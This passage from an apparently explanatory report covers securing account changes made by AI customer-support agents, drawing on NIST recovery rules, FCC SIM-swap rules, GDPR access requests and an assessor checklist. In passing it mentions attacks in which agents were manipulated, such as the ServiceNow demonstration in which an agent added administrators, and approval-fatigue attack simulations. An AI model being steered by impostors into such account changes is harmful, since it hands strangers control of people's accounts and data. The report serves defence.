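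Showing people the exact details helped, but those shown only these details still approved more than two in five harmful requests. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. Two thirds of the harmful requests were dangerous only because of something the agent had done earlier, which is harder to spot than a strange email address. Even when the danger was visible in the request itself, people with the best display approved 7 of 40 such requests.

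An approval page for an email change should therefore list the addresses and explain the consequence. "Anyone who can read mail at this address will be able to reset your password" gives Eva more useful information than "Update contact details". But a clearer page can also create false confidence. In the last of its three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

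Coding agents can ask for approval hundreds of times, but most people rarely change their email address, so an unexpected request to approve a change should stand out. It won't if the company also asks for approval of every delivery note and newsletter setting. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and found that reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky. A company would do better to choose a short list of sensitive account actions in advance than to let a model decide each time whether an action is risky enough to need approval.

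Kodathala and colleagues found some support for this in a simulation of an approver who tires. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions with no approval prompts, 35% with prompts for every action and 31% with prompts only for amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks under the selective policy used actions that no longer needed approval, so a short list of actions requiring approval has to contain the right ones.

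### The cost of another step

Companies also worry that extra steps will drive customers away, and some evidence suggests that approval slows people down. Anthropic reports that business users who let its coding agent work without manual approval submitted about 25% more code changes, although the people who chose that mode may have been more productive anyway. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the most effective prompt lowered volunteers' approval of harmless requests by six percentage points compared with the simplest one. Neither result measures how many shoppers or bank customers would give up.

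The burden on customers depends mostly on how often the company asks for approval. Suppose a shop handles 100,000 support requests a month, and 1,000 of them would change an email address. If each approval takes 33 seconds, approving every request would take customers about 917 hours in total, while approving only the email changes would take about nine. Most customers would never see a prompt, and those who did would be making a change that could make them lose the account if it were fraudulent. Friction is therefore a much stronger objection to requiring approval for every request than to requiring it for email changes alone.

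### When the customer has nothing left to approve with

The objection from locked-out customers is harder to answer. Eva could approve her new address because she still had a phone that the shop already trusted. If she had lost the phone and could no longer open her old mailbox, she would be asking to replace the things that would prove who she is. A new phone or address wouldn't prove her identity, because an impostor could offer one too.

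ASU doesn't remove this difficulty. To enrol a first passkey, it requires a one-time token that reaches the owner by a separate route. For Eva, the obvious route is her old mailbox, which she can't use. The shop would repeat the mistake behind the Instagram takeovers if it sent the token to an address she gives in the chat. The proof assumes that only the owner can enrol the first device, but during account recovery the company can't be sure of that. An impostor who enrolled a phone could validly approve every later change.

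Meta has promised to check the supplied address against existing account information, but this has a similar limit because it helps only customers who still have one of the older addresses. A recovery code or a second enrolled device would solve the problem for customers who set one up in advance, but everyone else needs a slower process.

**Notices to the old address.** The company can send a warning to every address and phone number on file before making the change. Most Instagram victims probably still controlled their old mailbox, so a notice there would have reached them, and complaints might have exposed the fault much sooner. A notice does little for a dormant account whose owner no longer reads that mailbox. It can also help an intruder who has already replaced the address on file, because the intruder would receive the warning and could object to the real owner's request. The company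 should therefore also notify addresses previously on file, and give more weight to an address that has been on the account for years than to one added last week.

A notice of an account change is most useful if the owner has time to respond before the change takes effect. A delay of several days prevents an impostor from taking over the account quickly, but a real owner who is locked out must wait just as long to get back in. An intruder who is already inside can keep reading messages in the meantime. The company could suspend payments and data downloads during the wait, but a stranger could then disrupt someone's account by claiming to have lost access to it. Suspending only the few actions that cause lasting harm would limit that problem.

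A trained employee reviewing a change can weigh evidence that doesn't fit a fixed rule, such as years of purchases from one household or an identity document. But callers can fool support staff, as they did at Twitter. Review is safer when the employee isn't under pressure from a live caller and a second person has to agree. Twitter's manual follow-up of archive requests, for example, reportedly stopped most of the attempted downloads. Reviewers should see the exact change and its consequence on a page that the support agent didn't write, for the same reason that Eva should.

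These safeguards are stronger together, because an impostor would have to deceive the reviewer and also go unnoticed by the owner throughout the delay. Some real owners will still fail, because a person with no working contact details, no old device and little account history may look the same as a stranger. A company that always lets such people in will also let in some strangers. It may reasonably accept that risk for an account with little in it, but it may have to refuse some real owners when an account holds money or private messages.

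## Which account actions to assess, and what existing rules require

Regulators and standards bodies wrote rules for account recovery, phone numbers and personal data before companies gave this work to AI agents. The rules apply to the organisation that runs the service, so its duties are the same whether an employee, a web form or an AI agent does the work.

| Rules | Who has to follow them | What they cover here |
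|---|---|---|
| NIST's digital identity guidelines | US government online services (others can choose to) | Account recovery, new login methods and notices |
| The Federal Communications Commission's customer data rules | US phone companies | Disclosure of customer data, changed passwords and addresses, and SIM changes |
| The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations in the EU, and others that offer goods or services to people there | Requests for a copy of personal data |

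An American online shop with no European customers could fall outside all three rules. It can still use them as a benchmark, because it also has to help customers who can't log in and turn away impostors.

### NIST's rules for account recovery

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) contain the most detailed recovery rules of the three. NIST wrote the guidelines to cover people who log in to government systems and does not intend them to constrain other standards. The guidelines list four general methods of recovery.

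| Method | How it works | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | The customer gets a code in advance and keeps it offline | At least 64 random bits, and it works once |
| Issued recovery code | The service sends a code to a recovery address | At least six digits, valid for 10 minutes by text or voice and 24 hours by email |
| Recovery contact | A trusted person receives the code and passes it on | The code can last up to 24 hours longer |
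| Repeated identity proofing | The customer repeats some of the identity checks from enrolment | Available only if the service checked the customer's identity at the start |

A six-digit code has only a million possible values, while a 64-bit code has about 18 billion billion. The six-digit code is safe only if it expires soon and the service limits wrong guesses. NIST requires a limit on guesses for both.

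A developer could misread NIST's wording for issued recovery codes. The service sends the code to a "claimant-chosen address", which in context means a recovery address the customer has already registered. A developer who read only that phrase could repeat the fault in Instagram's recovery tool, which sent links to any address the requester supplied.

NIST also requires the service to send a confirmation code to a new recovery address before accepting it. The code catches typing errors, but it proves only that somebody can read mail at the new address. The service needs separate evidence that the account's owner wants to add the address.

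The proof required for recovery depends on the account's authentication assurance level, which is NIST's measure of the strongest login the account supports. A password alone reaches level 1, and two factors can reach level 2. Level 3 also requires a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device.

| Highest login level | What the customer needs for recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | One recovery code, whether saved, issued or sent to a contact |
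| 2 | Two codes obtained by different methods, or one code plus a login factor that still works, or repeated identity proofing |
| 3 | The same as level 2 after ordinary identity proofing, but a biometric match if the original proofing took place in person at the highest level |

An emailed code is therefore enough to recover an account protected only by a password, but not one with two-factor authentication. Twitter's support tools in 2020 would have failed to meet this requirement, because anyone who controlled them could turn off two-factor authentication.

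Under NIST's definition, a customer who has forgotten a password but can still log in another way doesn't need account recovery. The service treats the new password as an additional authenticator (an authenticator is anything a customer uses to prove who they are at login). NIST doesn't let a customer use a weak login to add a stronger authenticator if the account already supports a stronger login. Under this rule, an intruder who has only the password can't enrol their own security key on an account with two-factor authentication.

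NIST also allows a service to design its own recovery method, such as "interaction with a CSP agent", if it carries out a risk analysis and documents the method. A CSP, or credential service provider, is the organisation that manages the logins. The "agent" is presumably an employee, but the condition makes just as much sense for an AI. If a support agent only has a code sent to a registered address, the service is using an ordinary issued code. If the model assesses whether a customer's story is credible, the service has designed its own method and should have a written risk analysis for it.

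### Notices, lost devices and access tokens

NIST requires a service to notify the customer whenever an account is recovered or an authenticator is added. The service must send the notice through every email address, phone number and app notification channel it has stored for this purpose, and explain what to do if the customer didn't make the request. After a recovery, it must also send a letter if its only contact for the customer, besides a postal address, is the address that received the recovery code. Otherwise, an intruder who controlled that address would receive both the code and the only warning.

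A service should support at least two notification addresses per customer. It also has to send the notice before overwriting an old email address. Otherwise, a program that notifies "the address on file" will send the warning to the new address.

NIST asks for less proof when a customer wants to cut off access. Someone reporting a lost security key needs only one authentication factor, because leaving a compromised authenticator active is usually worse than cancelling a good one by mistake. A company could likewise let its support agent lock an account on fairly weak evidence but require much stronger evidence to unlock it.

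NIST says a service must not treat an access token alone as a sign that the customer is present, since a token can stay valid long after the customer has left. NIST wrote this rule for applications in general, but it also matters for personal agents. A bank that receives a valid token from an agent can infer that the customer once granted some access, but it should get fresh confirmation from the customer before adding a payee or changing an address.

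### Phone companies and SIM changes

Many companies text one-time codes to their customers, so a phone company's mistake can expose accounts at other companies. In a SIM swap, a fraudster gets the phone company to move a victim's number to a SIM in another phone. In port-out fraud, the fraudster gets the number moved to another provider. Either way, the fraudster receives the victim's calls and texts, including any one-time codes.

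The US Federal Communications Commission's *Safeguards on the disclosure of customer proprietary network information* require phone companies to authenticate customers before disclosing data about their phone service, whether the customer calls, uses an online account or visits a shop. Callers must generally give a password before the company can discuss their call records.

Phone companies must also notify customers when their password or address changes. FindLaw's copy of the *Safeguards*, last updated in January 2025, specifies a voicemail or text to the phone number of record, or mail to the address of record. The company must not send the notice to the new contact details or reveal the changed information.

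It makes sense to leave the new address out of the notice sent to the old mailbox or phone number, because someone else may now be using them. The owner can still object without seeing the new address. A company can show both addresses on an approval page on the owner's enrolled phone, where the owner needs them to judge the exact change.

Phone companies can agree on different authentication rules with business customers that have a dedicated account representative and a contract that specifically covers data protection. An AI agent that serves both these customers and others would need to apply the right rules to each, preferably based on an account setting that callers can't influence.

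In December 2023 the FCC (2023) published stricter rules for SIM changes. Mobile providers would have to authenticate customers securely before moving a number and notify them immediately of any request. The SIM rules also cover resellers of mobile service (*47 C.F.R. § 64.2010*). Providers must also offer customers a lock that blocks SIM changes and transfers, and investigate fraud promptly, according to Nelson Mullins' *CPNI privacy cyber security and TCPA update*.

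The older rules on authentication and notices are in force, but the status of the SIM rules is less clear. The FCC first set a date of 8 January 2024 for part of its order and delayed the paragraphs that needed approval from the White House budget office. tlp.law's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024) reports that the FCC later delayed compliance with the whole order until that approval, but refused to grant a waiver lasting until March 2025. The budget office approved the rules on 15 January 2025, and Nelson Mullins wrote that they would take effect once the FCC published a notice of the approval. It is unclear whether the FCC has done so, and mobile providers should check before relying on any compliance date.

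The FCC's draft of the order barred employees who deal with customers from seeing customer data until the customer had authenticated. This safeguard suits AI agents particularly well. If a company keeps a customer's record out of the model's input until the login system has confirmed who is asking, the model can't disclose that record to an impostor who fails the check, however persuasive. The draft also required providers to have a process for failed authentication attempts and to keep records of SIM requests.

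### Requests for personal data under the GDPR

The GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. If an AI support agent can produce that copy, one mistake could give a stranger all the personal data held about a customer.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, summarises companies' duties in *Right of access* (2025). People can request their data in any form and without giving a reason. A customer who asks for their data in a support chat may therefore have made a valid legal request, and the company should pass it to whoever handles such requests. An agent that rejects it as outside its job could make the company miss the deadline for responding.

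Organisations must reply without undue delay and within a month, though they can extend this deadline by two months for a complex request. This leaves time for a proper identity check, so a company doesn't have to let a model release the file during the conversation.

The EDPB distinguishes authentication from identification (finding the data that belongs to the requester). Agents sometimes failed at identification in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, and ServiceNow's account linking failed at authentication.

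An organisation may ask for more evidence if it has reasonable doubts about the requester's identity, but only as much as it needs, and it may use that evidence only to deal with the request. An agent that asks everyone for a passport scan would break this rule and leave the company with a collection of scans to protect. According to *EDPB updated guidelines on right of access to personal data* (2023), logging in is usually sufficient, and demanding a copy of an identity document from someone who has already authenticated is disproportionate.

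According to Inside Privacy's *Guidance on how to identify data subjects*, Bavaria's regulator for public bodies gives examples of reasonable doubt about a requester's identity. They include a request to reply to contact details the person hasn't used before, and a request with unusual form or wording. The contact details are the better signal for an automated system, because ordinary code can compare them with the record, while anyone can now use a language model to write a convincing letter.

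The EDPB recommends existing digital channels, such as a download button inside the customer's account. Jisc, a UK organisation that provides technology services to education, points out that requests from outside those channels are difficult to verify, because many services know only an account name and have never linked it to a real person. A passport scan may prove the sender's name without proving that the account is theirs. For such a service, a stricter document check adds little, and evidence that the sender controls the account is more useful.

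A person can also make a request on someone else's behalf, as a legal guardian does for a child. Similarly, when a personal agent requests its owner's data, the company needs evidence of both the owner's identity and the agent's authority.

The EU is revising these rules. Member states agreed their position on changes to data protection and privacy law on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They were then to negotiate the final text with the other EU institutions, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing duties apply until those negotiations produce a new law.

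### Assessing each action

A company that adds an AI agent to its support system should assess each account action separately, because the possible harm and the right check differ from one action to another. The table combines the rules above with safeguards suggested by the earlier incidents. For most companies, its last two columns describe good practice rather than legal duties.

| Action | What the wrong person gains | Can the company undo it? | Whom to notify | Check outside the model |
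|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reset link | The account, unless a second factor stops them | It can restore control, but not lost privacy | Every contact on file | Send it only to an address on file before the conversation |
| Set a password | A working password, without opening a mailbox | It can restore control, but not lost privacy | Every contact on file | Let the customer set it on the company's own page after authentication |
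| Change an email address or phone number | Future codes, reset links and warnings | Yes, if it kept the old details, but not lost privacy | The old contacts, before the change | Get the owner's approval of the exact change |
| Remove or reset 2FA | A login that needs only the password | It can restore 2FA, but someone may already have entered | Every contact and enrolled device | Require another enrolled factor or two separate recovery proofs |
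| Unlock an account | More chances to try a password | Yes, if nobody has entered | Every contact on file | Keep the limit on failed logins and require a full login |
| End sessions | The ability to log the owner out | Yes, the owner can log in again | Every contact on file | Require one factor and limit repeated requests |
| Open a session | Everything that a login allows | It can end the session, but not lost privacy | Every contact on file | Let only the login system create sessions |
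| Link another account or add a user | Access that may survive a password change | It can remove the access, but perhaps not its effects | The owner and other administrators | Authenticate both accounts and get approval for the exact permissions |
| View contact details | Facts that help an impostor | No | The owner, if a stranger saw them | Limit the lookup to the authenticated customer |
| Export history or messages | Years of private data, perhaps including other people's | No | Every contact, before releasing the file | Require a fresh login and delay the release |
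| Change a delivery or payout address | Goods or money | Usually only before the goods or money leave | Every contact on file | Get the owner's approval and hold the first payout |

The company can reverse several of these changes in its database, but the account owner may be harmed before it does. An assessor should therefore ask whether an employee could reverse an unauthorized change and how long the change would probably last.

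A session is the period after login when a website remembers the customer. Ending a session and opening one need very different checks, even though one menu may offer both. If an agent ends the wrong customer's sessions, that customer only has to log in again, but opening a session for the wrong person bypasses the password and the second factor. NIST requires a service to create the secret that identifies a session in direct response to an authentication event, so a support agent should have no tool that creates one on request.

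Unlocking an account can help an attacker even though it doesn't reveal a password. Services often lock accounts after too many wrong guesses, and an agent that clears both the lock and the guess counter gives an attacker another full set of attempts. The program should keep the earlier failures on record after an unlock.

A changed payout address can cause a loss without an account takeover. The next payment goes to somebody else, while the owner's password, email address and security settings stay the same. A company that monitors only logins and password changes could miss the change. The owner should see the full destination before approving it, because a shortened account number might hide the difference.

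Adding a user can be harder to notice than changing a password because the owner can still log in normally. In the demonstration against ServiceNow, the new user was an administrator. The approval request should list what the new user will be able to do, since "add a colleague" could mean read-only access or control of the whole system.

### Actions that are more dangerous together

An email change followed by a password reset can give an attacker control of an account that has no second factor, even if each step passed its own check. The email change alone doesn't reveal the current password, and a reset link normally goes to the owner's mailbox, but after the change the link can go to the attacker's address.

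Suppose a shop's check on email changes lets an impostor through once in 1,000 attempts. Its check on password resets, tested separately, has the same failure rate. Someone who multiplied the two figures would put the risk of both failures at one in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

This calculation is correct only if the checks are independent, and they are not. A person passes the reset check by reading mail at the address on file. An impostor who has just changed that address is certain to pass, so the reset check adds no protection and the combined risk is 0.001 × 1, or one in 1,000.

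The same problem can undermine NIST's requirement for two recovery codes. An emailed code and a saved code normally provide separate evidence, but a customer may have stored the saved code in the same mailbox. A company can't always discover this, but it can prevent its own agent from adding a phone number and then accepting a code sent to that number, which would create a similar overlap.

Testing every possible sequence would take a long time, because the table's 11 actions make 110 ordered pairs of different actions and 990 ordered sets of three. It is quicker to list the proof each action requires and the new proof it gives the requester, then look for any action that gives a proof that another action requires. In the shop example, an email change gives the requester control of the address on file, which the shop accepts as proof for a password reset.

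The company can break that connection by not treating a recently changed email address as proof of identity. For a set period after the change, it could send password reset links only to the old address or require another authentication factor. This would delay some honest customers, such as someone who switches email providers and forgets their password the next day. Most customers wouldn't notice, because they rarely need to change their email address and reset their password within a few days.

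The program has to store this waiting period with the account. If it is recorded only in the conversation, someone could avoid it by starting a new chat or calling the phone team. When agents pass tasks to one another, as ServiceNow's do, the program must enforce the waiting period even if the agent that receives the password request has no information about the earlier email change.

A low-risk action can also become more serious when combined with another. Ending all sessions is normally a good response to a suspected intrusion, and the owner can log back in. After an unauthorized email change, however, it could close the owner's only working session and leave them unable to reverse the change. The program could check for recent account changes and keep the owner's older device logged in while someone reviews those changes.

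### Questions for an assessor

OWASP's advice on excessive agency is to limit an agent's tools, permissions and freedom to act without approval. NIST's identity rules also address who is entitled to make the request. An assessor can cover both by asking the questions below. The answers should come from code, permission settings, logs and trials on the company's own test accounts, because a model's description of its own limits is poor evidence of what the software will let it do.

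1. **Which account actions can the agent cause?** The list should include actions available through other agents, shared code and tools that came with the product. ServiceNow's example agent could create administrators at companies that had never used it. The company should remove any tool that the agent doesn't need.

2. **Who supplies each value in a tool call?** For a reset, the program should take the address from the account record. For a lookup, it should take the customer number from the login session. Any value that comes from the conversation needs its own check.

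3. **What proves that the requester owns the account?** A name, email address or order number may find the record without proving anything about the person asking. The assessor should also check whether the agent ever reveals the facts that the company accepts as proof.

4. **Can support bypass a stronger login?** If customers normally need two factors, a support agent shouldn't be able to remove one of them with weaker evidence. For a recovery method of its own design, the company should have the risk analysis that NIST describes.

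5. **What happens if a check fails or doesn't respond?** The program should refuse the change, however many times the agent proposes it.

6. **Who approves the change, and what do they see?** The account's owner should approve the exact change through a channel that neither the agent nor the person in the chat controls.

7. **Where does the warning go?** The assessor should change the email address on a test account and confirm that the old address receives the notice. The notice should explain how to stop or reverse the change, and the owner should be able to follow those instructions without the new password.

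8. **How many attempts can someone make?** The limit should apply to the targeted account across chat, phone and web forms. NIST requires limits on guesses at recovery codes, but an agent also needs a limit on repeated requests for the same sensitive change.

9. **Do the results match the permissions?** The assessor should compare every tool call, as well as the final database, with what the requester was entitled to do.

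10. **Which measurement would reveal a fault, and who watches it?** For each sensitive action, the company should choose a count that ought to stay at zero, such as reset links sent to unrecorded addresses, and make someone responsible for responding when it rises.

11. **Can the company find and help everyone affected?** Its logs should connect each request to the customer, agent, tool call, approval and change. They should also show which records an intruder opened afterwards. Staff should practise restoring an account from these logs before they have to do it for thousands of people.

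12. **What will trigger another assessment?** A new model can use the same tools differently, and a small software update can give an old model new powers. A company should repeat the relevant checks after either kind of change, and after any change to the recovery process, even if nobody has touched the AI.

The company also needs to know who can turn off each action without waiting for a meeting, and how locked-out customers will get help while it is off. Twitter's restrictions on its support tools in 2020 affected legitimate users. If a company can disable only email changes, its agent can keep answering questions about deliveries while engineers repair the fault.
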